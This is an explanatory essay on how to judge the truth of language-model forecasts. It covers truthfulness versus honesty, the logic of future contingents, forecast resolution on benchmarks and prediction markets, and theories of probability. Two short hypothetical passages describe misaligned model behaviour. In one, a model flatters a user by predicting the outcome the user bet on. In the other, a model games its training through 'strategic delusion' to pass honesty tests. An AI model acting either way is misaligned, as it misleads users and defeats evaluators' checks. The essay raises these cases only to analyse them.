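# Evaluating the truth of language model forecasts and counterfactual claims

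## The kinds of claim, and the ways in which a claim can be good

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people now ask them about the future, such as whether a court will strike down a law, a drug will pass its trial, or a central bank will lower its interest rate. People also ask about things that never happened, like how the economy would look if the bank had acted sooner. The chatbots answer in fluent sentences and exact-looking numbers. A reader can check some of these answers within a week and others never, and it is hard to tell which from the wording. Telling them apart draws on fairly old subjects, including the logic of statements about the future, the scoring of weather forecasts, and the study of cause and effect.

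To get a forecast from a language model, someone writes a prompt with the question, a date by which it will be resolved, and usually a request for a probability. A search tool often adds news articles to the prompt. The model then generates text piece by piece, frequently several paragraphs of reasoning, and ends with a number or a sentence. A final number such as "70%" is generated the same way as the rest of the text. The procedure does not force it to match any quantity inside the model, and a second run on the same prompt may well end in "60%".

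### Five kinds of statement

Suppose that a central bank left its interest rate alone in March and that its committee votes again in June. It is now May, and a user asks a model about the bank. The model might write any of the following:

- a flat prediction: "The bank will cut its rate in June."
- a stated probability: "There is a 70% chance that the bank will cut in June."
- a conditional forecast: "If inflation for May comes in below 2%, there is a 90% chance of a cut in June."
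- a counterfactual about the world: "Had the bank cut in March, unemployment would be lower now."
- a counterfactual about the model: "Without that article on the governor's speech, I would have said 40%."

The bank's announcement in June settles whether the flat prediction was true, but not whether the stated probability was right, since a cut is compatible with both 70% and 30%. The conditional forecast doesn't cover the case where inflation stays above 2%, so in that case the June vote doesn't directly test it. It also doesn't imply that low inflation would cause the cut, because a weak economy might cause both. A causal forecast is a claim about what an action will lead to, such as "if the bank cuts in June, unemployment will fall by winter". It is easy to confuse with a conditional forecast because both begin with "if".

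Everyone knows that the "if" part of the counterfactual about the world is false. The bank did not cut rates in March, and nobody will learn from a later announcement what the economy would have been like if it had. The sentence about the article has the same grammar, but the model still exists, so a sceptic can delete the article from the prompt and run the model again. It is harder than it looks to tell whether that rerun tests what the sentence claims.

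### True, justified, calibrated, honest, useful

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three ways in which a forecast can be good, called consistency, quality and value. *Forecast verification*, a guide from JWGFVR, a working group of verification researchers, defines consistency as agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's best judgement, quality as agreement with what happened, and value as the help the forecast gives a decision maker. Consistency is close to what most people would call honesty. For language models, justification needs to be added to Murphy's list as a separate item.

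Whether a claim is true depends only on what it says and what the world is like. "The bank will cut rates in June" is true if the bank cuts rates in June, whatever evidence the model had. Justification depends on the evidence available when the claim was made. If every member of the committee had promised a cut, but an oil shock the night before the vote changed their minds, the prediction would have been justified but false. A model that confused two central banks could correctly predict a cut from news about the wrong one, without any justification.

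Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If a model predicts interest rate cuts at ten meetings, gives each a 60% probability, and all ten cuts happen, then every prediction came true but the probabilities were badly calibrated, because 60% was far too low. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, about 30% of the cuts it gives a 70% probability will not happen.

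Dougherty (2024) points out in *Honesty and the Truth* that an assertion can be honest or true without being both. For example, if a user mentions having bet money on an interest rate cut, a model may predict one because training has rewarded agreeable answers, even though its own assessment (assuming for now that it has one) favours no change. If the bank then cuts rates, the model's prediction was true but dishonest.

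A true prediction of a June rate cut is no use to a homeowner who fixed her mortgage rate in April, and a false prediction can still be useful. If the model predicts a cut of half a point, and another homeowner waits to fix her rate because of it, she saves money even though the bank cuts by only a quarter.

### Truthful systems and negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, applied this vocabulary to whole AI systems. Their three definitions, with S standing for any statement, are:

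- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. No other pair entails the third. A truthful system could in principle be dishonest, by stating truths that it disbelieves. Evans and colleagues claim only that a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed" to be honest, presumably because a system that spoke against its beliefs would need enormous luck to be right every time. They also note that a system that never states or believes anything satisfies all three definitions, so developers must also aim for informative answers. In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states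 falsehoods.

They wanted standards for AI to rest on truthfulness and not on honesty alone. One reason is that a judge can check whether a statement is true without deciding what it means for a program to believe something. A developer could also defeat an honesty rule by building a system so opaque that nobody could show what it believed. An honesty rule also leaves a loophole they call strategic delusion. For example, a broker's model might earn more when clients expect a rate cut. If training rewards it both for honesty and for predicting cuts, the model could collect both rewards by coming to believe in cuts that the evidence does not support, and it would still pass every honesty test.

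Evans and colleagues propose a rule against negligent suspected falsehoods rather than all falsehoods. A suspected falsehood is a statement that is "unacceptably likely to be false". The rule targets these because the people enforcing it do not always know what is false. The statement must also be negligent, meaning that an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem, because it would be unfair to penalise a system if all its information suggested the statement was true. A judge of negligence considers what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the topic, and what standards of evidence apply in that field, but not why the system made the statement. Evans and colleagues expected the standard to differ between domains and to become stricter as the technology improved.

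Both reasons matter more for forecasts than for ordinary facts. In May nobody knows whether "the bank will cut in June" is false, so nobody could apply a plain ban on falsehoods until the vote. But an evaluator can ask in May whether the sentence claims more than the evidence supports. Evans and colleagues give the example of a claim about the weather on a particular day next year, which evaluators would compare with their own estimate based on the usual weather there. They add that a statement more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves (and a confident probability can fail by being too high or too low).

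Oddly, this means that a true statement can count as a negligent falsehood. If the evidence in May supports a probability of about 60% for a cut, an unqualified "the bank will cut" may be a negligent falsehood, and it remains one after the bank has cut. The prediction that failed because of the oil shock was false but not negligent. The target's full name, "negligent suspected-falsehood", is clumsier but more accurate, since it doesn't imply that the statement is false. In effect, the standard tests whether statements are justified, in the hope that fewer unjustified statements will mean fewer false ones.

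That trade is sensible for the June vote, because the outcome will eventually show how good the evaluators' own estimates were. For the claim about March, evaluators will never have an outcome to check their estimates against. *Truthful AI* gives a similar example, the effect of minimum wage laws on unemployment, about which informed people disagree without any of them making an obvious error. In such cases, Evans and colleagues propose counting overconfident statements as negligent and accepting suitably hedged ones. A model could therefore meet the standard on every counterfactual by hedging, and users would learn little. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that avoid excessive caveats, and they suggest follow-up questions as a further safeguard. For example, a user could ask whether a day of independent research would change her mind. But the answer would be a causal forecast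 about what would happen if she did the research, and somebody would have to check that forecast too.

This proposal dates from when GPT-3 was the standard example of a language model. Later writers have used the distinction between truthfulness and honesty more than the proposed standard itself. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception, warns that judges with biased views of what is true would give a bad training signal, which could teach models to flatter or deceive them. It also questions whether truthfulness is always desirable, even when judges can assess it. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports the complaint that truthfulness is just another word for accuracy and that most truthfulness benchmarks mainly measure accuracy, but lists this among the intuitive arguments for and against such research that it considers dubious.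 The philosopher N.G. Laskowski disagrees with Evans and colleagues. He holds that chatbots should be honest and not merely truthful, according to *Book Chapter*, a notice from MINT, the research group he is affiliated with. *How to ensure AI tells you the truth*, from the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell for a legal duty to design AI that tells the truth.

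*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "truthful" to mean that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true. Evans and colleagues call this "honest" instead. Separately, Claude is meant to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes a dishonest system, which makes assertions contrary to what it internally "believes", from an incompetent one, which fails to form accurate beliefs.

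### Whether a model asserts anything

These definitions of honesty apply to what a system asserts or states, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024) collect the arguments in *Chatting with Bots*. Assertion seems to require that the speaker understand the words, be capable of belief and intention, keep some track of what the listener thinks, and answer to norms. On one demanding version of the last requirement, which Williams and Bayne attribute to Butlin and Viebahn, a loss of credibility must be bad for the speaker, and it is hard to see how it could be bad for a chatbot. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) states flatly that chatbots make no assertions because they have no beliefs or intentions, but admits that not everyone accepts this.

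On the other side, chatbot output often has the function of informing people. Chatbots also switch between stating, asking and pretending, and they will defend a statement or withdraw it when challenged. Williams and Bayne call the output "proto-assertion", comparing it to a toddler's answer of "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) accepts the label "quasi-assertion" but doubts that it changes how a listener learns from the output. An employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker can inform passengers, and it is unclear why the same words from a computer would not.

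The dispute matters less for the question of truth than it might seem to. The philosopher G.E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true and yet is absurd to assert. The bank version would be "The bank will cut in June, but I don't believe that it will." Both halves may be true, and the absurdity comes only from asserting them together, so whether a sentence is true is a separate question from whether someone can sensibly assert it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. The models mostly rated them worse than coherent sentences and better than contradictions, as people do. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average (40 with the models' reasoning mode off) if the speaker in the story was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But the models' written reasoning suggested that they were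 applying a remembered rule about the paradox. The experiment shows that models can recognise an assertion, but it doesn't settle whether they make assertions themselves.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's sentences have truth values. On their view, if Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true, whether or not Claude has a mind or an intention to communicate. People who complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" also assume that its output has meaning, since meaningless output could not misdescribe anything. Their opponents follow a tradition, associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, in which words have meaning only through a speaker's intention to communicate. On that view, the chatbot's output might have no truth value, but we could still assess the belief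 a reader forms from it. The homeowner reads "the bank will cut in June" as an ordinary English sentence, comes to expect a cut, and puts off fixing her mortgage. The bank's vote will determine whether her expectation is true or false.

The dispute does bear on honesty, which requires beliefs and sincere assertions, and on what deserves checking. Anthropic's document separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. If a user asks for a newspaper story dated July, and the story reports a June cut, the model has not made a forecast, and it would be a mistake to score the story as one. The "I" in "I would have said 40%" raises another difficulty, because *Chatbot apologies* doubts that a chatbot could have first-person beliefs even if it had others. One can avoid this difficulty by reading the sentence as a claim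 that the program outputs 40% when given the same prompt without the article, though users may not read it that way.

For each of the five kinds of claim, we can ask what would make the claim true, what evidence could check it, and what would remain undetermined even with all that evidence. None of these questions has a short answer for the claim that a cut in March would have lowered unemployment. The answers seem easy for the flat prediction, since a cut in June would make it true, the bank's announcement could check it, and nothing would remain undetermined. But philosophers have argued since antiquity about the first answer, because it is not obvious that the prediction is already true in May.

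## When a prediction is true

Aristotle raised the difficulty in chapter 9 of *On Interpretation* with two opposite predictions, one that a sea battle will take place tomorrow and the other that it won't. One of them, it seems, must be true today. But if it is already true today that the fleets will fight, it is hard to see how the admirals could still call the battle off. Philosophers call such sentences future contingents, meaning statements about events that may or may not happen. Aristotle's text is short, and its readers disagree about what he concluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives a fuller version of the argument, close to one that the logician Richard Lavenham discussed around 1380. Applied in May to the prediction about the bank, it goes like this:

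1. Either the bank will cut its rate in June or it will not.
2. If the bank will cut in June, then it was already true in April that it would cut in June.
3. Nobody can change the past, so whatever was true in April is now unpreventable.
4. Whatever follows from something unpreventable is unpreventable too. That the bank will cut in June follows from its having been true in April that it would.
5. So if the bank will cut in June, nobody can now prevent the cut.
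6. By the same reasoning, if the bank will not cut, nobody can now bring a cut about.
7. So whatever the bank does in June, it will do of necessity.

Line 1 usually rests on the principle that every statement is true or false. If "the bank will cut" is false, then "the bank will not cut" must be true. Calling something "necessary" here means only that no one can prevent it. The bank's March decision is necessary in this sense now, though it wasn't in February.

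Some short versions of the argument go from the trivial claim that, necessarily, if the prediction is true then the bank will cut, to the claim that if the prediction is true then the bank will necessarily cut. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. People often object to the argument on these grounds, but the objection doesn't apply to the version above, which derives the necessity from the premise that the past is fixed. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of the earlier lines.

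The argument is a problem only if the June decision is still open. In *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, the philosopher John MacFarlane calls a moment indeterministic if several complete histories of the world obey the laws of nature and share the same past up to that moment, but diverge afterwards. If there is only one such history, every prediction is already true or false, and the only problem is finding out which. Many forecasting questions are uncertain more because we don't know the facts than because the outcome is open. For example, in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked models to forecast, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first official estimate of British growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The quarter was already over, and only the statisticians' estimate was still to come.

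### Four ways to stop the argument

In the 1920s and 30s the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz added a third value, "undetermined", to true and false. In May, he would count both "the bank will cut in June" and its denial as undetermined. This treats the two possibilities alike, which seems right if nothing in May favours either. But in his logic an "or" sentence with two undetermined halves is also undetermined. Line 1 therefore isn't true, which stops the argument, yet "either the bank will cut or it won't" seemed to be the one thing anybody could safely say in May. Arthur Prior showed that no adjustment to Łukasiewicz's rules would help. If the value of an "or" sentence depends only on the values of its halves, then "the bank will cut or it won't" must get the same value as "the bank will cut or the bank will cut". Prior also pointed out that Aristotle counted the either-or sentence as already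 true.

Richmond Thomason's 1970 theory avoids this by defining truth in terms of whole futures. A statement is true now if it is true in every possible future, false if it is false in every possible future, and otherwise neither. The bank cuts in some of the futures possible in May and not in others, so the prediction is neither true nor false. But in every one the bank either cuts or doesn't, so line 1 is true. Logicians call this method supervaluation. It gives up the principle that every statement is true or false but keeps the either-or sentence that the principle was supposed to support. The argument then fails at line 3. In a future with a June cut, it was true in April that the bank would cut, yet futures without a cut are also still possible, so the cut is preventable. The main oddity is that an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is true.

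William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, also rejected line 3 but held that the prediction is already true or false, because he believed that God knows what people will freely choose. On his view, one of the possible futures will actually happen, and a prediction is true if it fits that future. He accepted that the past is fixed only for statements that are really about the past. Later writers would call it a hard fact that the governor gave a speech in April, and a soft fact that it was true in April that the bank would cut in June, because the second depends on what happens in June. Ockham's view fits ordinary speech better than its rivals. Someone who says that it will be sunny in London tomorrow is claiming more than that it might be sunny, but not that it must be.

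Critics ask what, in May, could make one future the actual one if the others are equally possible. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green, who nicknamed the actual future the "thin red line", added an objection in 1994. Someone can sensibly say that a coin will land heads but might land tails, and that if it did land tails, it would land tails again on the next toss, although it could still land heads. That remark needs a fact about what the coin would do at a moment that never arrives, so every unrealised moment needs a red line of its own. Belnap and Green argued that the rules for such lines would leave no branching at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one of their rules was stronger than a believer in the actual future needs, and reports that Belnap later found a weaker rule plausible. The logician Peter Øhrstrøm concludes that there is no strong argument against the theory.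 He may be right, but the theory has a serious drawback. If the bank is going to hold in June, there must still be a fact about what it would have done in July after a June cut, and it is unclear how anybody could check it.

MacFarlane gives the fourth answer in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*. He thinks both sides are right about something. It would be arbitrary to call the prediction true in May, when both futures are open, but perverse not to in June, once the cut has been announced. He concludes that a statement's truth depends on when someone assesses it as well as when the speaker made it. A prediction is true, as assessed at a given moment, if it is true on every history that passes through both that moment and the moment of speaking. For someone assessing in May, some of those histories have no cut, but for someone assessing in late June, they all include one. Like Thomason,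 MacFarlane keeps line 1 and rejects line 3.

MacFarlane's view matches what people say both when a prediction is made and later, but it means that the same sentence can get two different verdicts without anyone making a mistake. In *Vindication and Self-Refutation*, Besson and Hattiangadi (2019) argue that the view ultimately refutes itself even if one grants all of MacFarlane's assumptions. The view also makes it unclear what a speaker in May should aim at. If she wants to say only what is true by the standard that applies when she speaks, she can't make any predictions about matters that are still open.

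### One prediction that comes out right

Suppose that in May a model writes "The bank will cut its rate in June", and the bank cuts. Did the model speak truly when it wrote the sentence? The four views give these answers:

| View | Is the prediction true in May? | In June, did it come out right? | In June, was it true when the model wrote it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third value (Łukasiewicz) | No, undetermined | Yes | No |
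| True on every possible future (Thomason) | No, neither true nor false | Yes | No |
| One actual future (Ockham) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truth depends on when one assesses | No, neither true nor false | Yes | Yes |

Whether the prediction came out right doesn't depend on which of the four views is correct. By late June, "the bank cut its rate in June" is an ordinary statement about the past, and it is true on all four. Someone running a forecasting tournament can therefore grade unhedged predictions or score probabilities without choosing a theory of time.

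The views differ on whether the prediction is already true in May. In *MacFarlane on Relative Truth*, Heck gives the example of Bill, who predicts a sea battle. If Bill's sentence is neither true nor false when he says it, then someone who says five minutes later "what Bill said was true" has not said anything true either. On Ockham's view, that second speaker may well be right, though she can't know it yet. On Thomason's theory, one can truly say in June that back in May the bank was going to cut, because that holds on every future still open, but not that the sentence was true in May. Prior preferred a theory on which predictions about open matters are false, so even after the cut he could not agree that the bank had been going to cut.

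Evans and colleagues propose that a truthful system states only truths, but whether a prediction breaks this rule depends on which account of truth is right. If Łukasiewicz or Thomason is right, a model breaks it whenever it makes a flat prediction about an open matter, even if the event later happens. If there is one actual future, the model breaks it only when the prediction fails. If truth depends on the time of assessment, evaluators in May and July can disagree about whether the model kept the rule, and both can be right. The negligence standard from Evans and colleagues avoids this problem because evaluators applying it consider only the evidence available in May.

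The views also differ over what the model should retract if the bank leaves its rate unchanged. If there is one actual future, the sentence was false from the start, and withdrawing it corrects a falsehood. On MacFarlane's view, the sentence is false as judged from July, which is a reason to withdraw it that nobody had in May. On Łukasiewicz's and Thomason's views, it is less clear what there is to withdraw, because the sentence was not false when the model wrote it. People say "I was wrong" about failed predictions, which seems to count mildly against these two views, although they may only mean that the event didn't happen.

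### Resolution in place of truth

Graders score a forecast against its resolution, the official decision that the answer was yes or no. Wang and colleagues define a forecasting question as a yes-or-no statement together with a rule that names the source for the outcome. In practice, the rules are much longer than the statements. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, released 1,417 questions whose resolution criteria are typically several hundred words long and cover sources, time windows and edge cases.

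To resolve "The bank will cut its rate in June", the people running the question have to specify which bank and which of its rates they mean, and the time zone in which June ends. They have to decide whether to count a cut made at an emergency meeting, or one announced in June that takes effect in July. They also have to name the source they will check for the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tell the models that write their questions to make sure that this source will exist when the date comes. The models can link to a page that an agency updates regularly, but they can't rely on a report that a consultancy might publish.

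A rule like this replaces what people care about with something they can look up. One question in Bosse and colleagues' set is whether a main decision of the COP30 climate conference would contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels". It would resolve as no if the conference decided to stop burning fossil fuels but worded the decision differently. The British growth question resolves on the first estimate, even if the statistics office later revises the figure.

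The official answer usually agrees with the ordinary one. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, somebody proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it stands. If somebody does, the question can go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, whose votes count in proportion to their stake. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events among the 140,582 on Polymarket in October 2025, or about 0.4%. This figure doesn't measure the error rate, because a wrong answer also stands if nobody challenges it. Disputed markets accounted for about $972 million of trading.

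More than $200 million of that went into a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others said that it lacked a tie or that the pieces didn't match. Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and the token holders voted "No". According to Wen and colleagues, traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote and that the interpretation was subjective. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, denied that anyone had manipulated it. Everybody could see what Zelenskyy was wearing, but they disagreed about the meaning of "suit". The word has no sharp boundary in ordinary English, so the token holders set one by vote after people had placed their bets.

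A market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship was clearly worded, but its question had the wrong form because it listed each possible winner as a separate outcome and allowed only one to resolve as true. As *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes, both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were declared winners. A model that predicted "Carlsen will win" and one that predicted "Nepomniachtchi will win" would both have been right in the ordinary sense, but the market had to mark one of them wrong.

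A forecaster on such a platform is predicting an official decision. If a model gave a 90% probability to "Zelenskyy will wear a suit" because it foresaw exactly what he would wear, its forecast would score badly against the market's resolution. A developer who trains a model on resolved questions rewards it for guessing how the people who resolve them will vote. Only a few events in every thousand are disputed, so this hardly matters on average. The cases where it does matter are mostly questions with contested words, where users would most like to know what the model means.

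### Questions that models write and resolve

Testing a forecaster takes many questions, and people are slow to resolve them. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert who needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance. They therefore had language models resolve the questions, then measured how often the models were wrong.

In the autumn of 2025, their system drafted 14,073 questions from about 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other models checked the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether another model could resolve them. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web to resolve each question. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

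The hired expert then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors by the system. It resolved one question as yes that should have been no, and one as no that should have been yes. It also answered two questions that it should have annulled, meaning withdrawn without an answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate the overall error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Across the full set, that would be about 70 wrong resolutions, with a range from about 25 to nearly 150. The comparison treats one expert's answers as correct, and Bosse and colleagues work for FutureSearch, so they were testing their own company's product.

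Their other main figure, that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous, deserves more caution. It is based on the expert annulling three of the 100 questions, and Bosse and colleagues compare it favourably with the forecasting platform Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. But an ambiguous question only needs annulling if events make its answer depend on the ambiguous wording. If Zelenskyy had worn military fatigues throughout May and June, nobody would have noticed that the word "suit" was ambiguous. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, about twice the rate the annulments suggest. They found another 16.8% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting.

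The errors arise because resolving a question as no often requires establishing that something did not happen, and agents that find no report of an event tend to conclude that it didn't occur. This works for an American attack on Greenland, which everyone would hear about. It failed for a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under particular orders, because finding out requires searching a database. The Gemini agents also accepted search-engine snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source, and on their own would not have annulled any questions.

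Wang and colleagues have a second agent check each generated question, and they drop any question whose outcome nobody can establish. This makes the test more reliable, but we learn little from it about predictions whose outcomes are hard to establish. They also report a different problem in OpenForesight, a set generated from news articles, where over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing.

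Wen and colleagues tested five models with web search on hard cases, 259 disputed Polymarket questions. Each model decided every question three times, and its majority answer matched the official result in 71% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The official results were decided by vote, so a model that repeated the voters' mistakes would score higher. The models had instructions to use only information from before the decision, but they may still have found some results online. In a second test, models tried to predict from the rules alone which questions traders would dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports rather than bad drafting. They may be right, but the models may also just be poor at spotting bad drafting.

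### Predictions with no date or threshold

Unlike the items in these sets, most of what a chatbot says about the future doesn't start out as a question. If it writes "Rates will come down" or "Unemployment will rise sharply", an evaluator has to decide what would count as being right.

Prior's logic had separate symbols for "it will be the case that" and "in so many units of time it will be the case that". Taken literally, "rates will come down" has the first form. It becomes true with the first cut, even if that is twenty years away, so a critic can never show that it was false. But users understand it to have a rough deadline. A homeowner choosing a mortgage, for example, takes it to mean something like "within months". "Sharply" is also inexact. A rise in unemployment of three percentage points is sharp and a rise of a tenth of a point isn't, but a rise of half a point might or might not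 count as sharp.

One option is to grade only the clear cases. Philosophers have also applied the supervaluation method to vague words, counting a sentence as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, and false if it is false on all of them. An evaluator could likewise mark "unemployment will rise sharply" as true if unemployment rises three points, false if it falls, and neither if it rises half a point. This adds nothing to what the model said, but it leaves many predictions ungraded, and people will disagree about which readings are reasonable.

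The more common option is to rewrite the prediction. Bosse and colleagues give their question-writing model the example "Will China and Taiwan go to war before 2027". Because "missile" is much easier to define than "war", they suggest asking instead whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. The two questions could have different answers, since a blockade or an invasion could start a war with fewer missiles, and an exchange of missiles could end after a day. The suggested version also moves the deadline two years earlier, to 2025, apparently by accident. Bosse and colleagues tell the model that faithfulness to the original question is desirable but less important than the quality of the new one, and they encourage it to move numerical thresholds to wherever the outcome is most uncertain.

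This is not a problem for Bosse and colleagues, because their forecasters see the rewritten question before they answer it. It is a problem if an evaluator adds a date, a threshold and a source to a sentence that a model has already written, and then reports that the model was wrong. "Unemployment will rise sharply" might become "the official unemployment rate for December will be at least one percentage point above the rate for May". If the rate rises by 0.9 points, the rewritten claim is false, but the model never mentioned one percentage point. The evaluator can ask the model to supply the date and threshold itself, as long as she does so before the outcome is known. She can then grade the answer fairly, but it is a new prediction that the user who read the original sentence never saw.

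## What a stated probability claims

Suppose that a model writes "There is a 70% chance that the bank will cut its rate in June", and the bank cuts. If everyone has agreed on the bank, the rate, the date and the source, they can easily settle whether the cut happened, but it is not clear that the cut made the forecast true. A cut would refute a forecast of 0%, and a decision to hold would refute a forecast of 100%, but any probability in between allows for both results, so neither can refute it.

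If "70%" is true or false, something other than the vote must make it so. Philosophers have proposed several candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sorts most of them into facts about the physical world, facts about evidence, and facts about someone's confidence.

### Candidates for the truth condition

The sentence might describe an objective chance. On this reading, it is true if the situation in May has a tendency of strength 0.7 to produce a cut, whatever anybody thinks. Karl Popper wanted chances like this to make sense of claims in quantum mechanics such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1600 years is 1/2". A physicist can check that claim by watching many radium atoms, but nobody can repeat May, and the philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about a tendency on one particular occasion are untestable. Another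 difficulty is a coin that has already landed under a cup. A sensible person would say it has a 50% chance of being heads, but on this reading that is false because the chance is now either 0 or 1.

An evidential reading handles the coin better. Here "70%" is true if some body of evidence supports a cut to degree 0.7. To check it, a second person would go through the same evidence and work out how strongly it points to a cut. The trouble is that there is no agreed way to do this. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a formula for cases with more than two possible outcomes. If there are k possible outcomes, and n of the N cases so far had the outcome in question, the probability that the next case has it is

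(n + λ/k) / (N + λ)

where λ sets how cautiously one learns from experience. Say that the bank can cut, hold or raise, and that 8 of 10 similar meetings ended in a cut. With λ = 3 the probability of another cut is 9/13, or 69%. With λ = 30 it is 18/40, or 45%. Neither the evidence nor logic fixes λ. Frank Ramsey, an early critic of such theories, said that he simply couldn't perceive these relations between evidence and conclusion. That seems too strong, since 5% would surely be wrong if every committee member had promised a cut, but the evidence may support a range of numbers and not one. A language model adds the difficulty that nobody can list the evidence behind its number, because much of it came from training.

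"70%" could also be a report of the speaker's own confidence, which is traditionally measured by betting. Someone is 70% confident of a cut if she would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70p, a bet that pays £1 if the bank cuts. Offering her bets can test this, although she may bluff or have no single price. But her report would be true even if she got her 70% from a horoscope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection to the most permissive theories of probability as confidence, which is that they lack a standard for degrees of belief comparable to truth for ordinary beliefs. Whether a model has any confidence to report is a separate problem, which we discuss later.

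On the frequency reading, the sentence is true if 70% of the cases in some named class ended in a cut. This reading is the easiest to check, because it only takes counting, but the hardest to apply to a single event such as a cut in June. Richard von Mises, who defended a version that requires infinite sequences of cases, held that "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us".

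Finally, the sentence may express a state of 70% confidence, much as "Careful!" expresses alarm, without describing anything or being true or false. One could still ask whether the speaker was sincere and the confidence reasonable. This view has difficulty when the probability claim is part of a longer sentence. Somebody who says "Either the inflation figures are wrong or a cut is likely" has not expressed high confidence in a cut, so "likely" must contribute something else to the meaning. *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (MacFarlane, 2019) discusses a sentence of this form, about snow ploughs and accidents.

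That essay is a response to the philosopher Sarah Moss, who agrees that believing in a 70% chance of a cut is simply being 70% confident of one. It doesn't require any belief about physical chances, frequencies, evidence or people's minds. But she thinks that the sentence still has a content of its own. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* contrasts her view with one on which the content is just "the bank will cut", with a degree of belief tacked on. For Moss, the content is the set of all probability functions that assign 0.7 to a cut. (Speakers don't need to grasp these sets, which are a theorist's device, according to a review of her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.)

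Moss also holds that people can know such contents. If 60% of the crowd at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying, someone can be justified in being 60% confident that Elwood, a man in the crowd, did so. But on her account, that person still doesn't know that Elwood is 60% likely to have climbed the fence, because they can't rule out that he is an exception.

Her view has trouble with the coin, though. She says that "Bond is probably in London" is false if Bond is not in London, because the two claims are inconsistent. By the same reasoning, once someone looks at the coin, "it is 50% likely to be heads" turns out false however the coin landed. MacFarlane points out that someone who thinks she knows now that heads is 50% likely must then expect to believe something false when she looks. As with flat predictions, he prefers to make truth depend on the assessor, specifically on the assessor's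 information. "70%" could then be true as assessed in May and false as assessed in July. The forecast still looks false after every vote, but neither the forecaster in May nor the assessor in July has made a mistake. The drawback is that two assessors with different information may never agree on whether the forecast is true.

### One meeting, two frequencies

Suppose two forecasters use the records of a dozen central banks to estimate the probability of a rate cut at one bank's June meeting. One looks at the 50 meetings that followed three months of falling inflation. The banks cut rates at 30 of them, so she says 60%. The other looks at the 40 meetings held while unemployment was rising. The banks cut rates at 32 of those, so he says 80%. The June meeting belongs to both classes.

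Both forecasters counted correctly and chose reasonable classes. Both could be perfectly calibrated over a long career, if meetings of her kind end in a cut 60% of the time and meetings of his kind 80% of the time. Neither has made an error, whatever the bank does in June. Whether both were right depends on how their probabilities are read. If they were describing an objective chance, at most one of them was right. If they were reporting their own confidence, or frequencies in different classes, both were right. On the evidential reading, both can be right because they used different evidence. If they had shared all their evidence and it supported only one number, at most one of them could be right.

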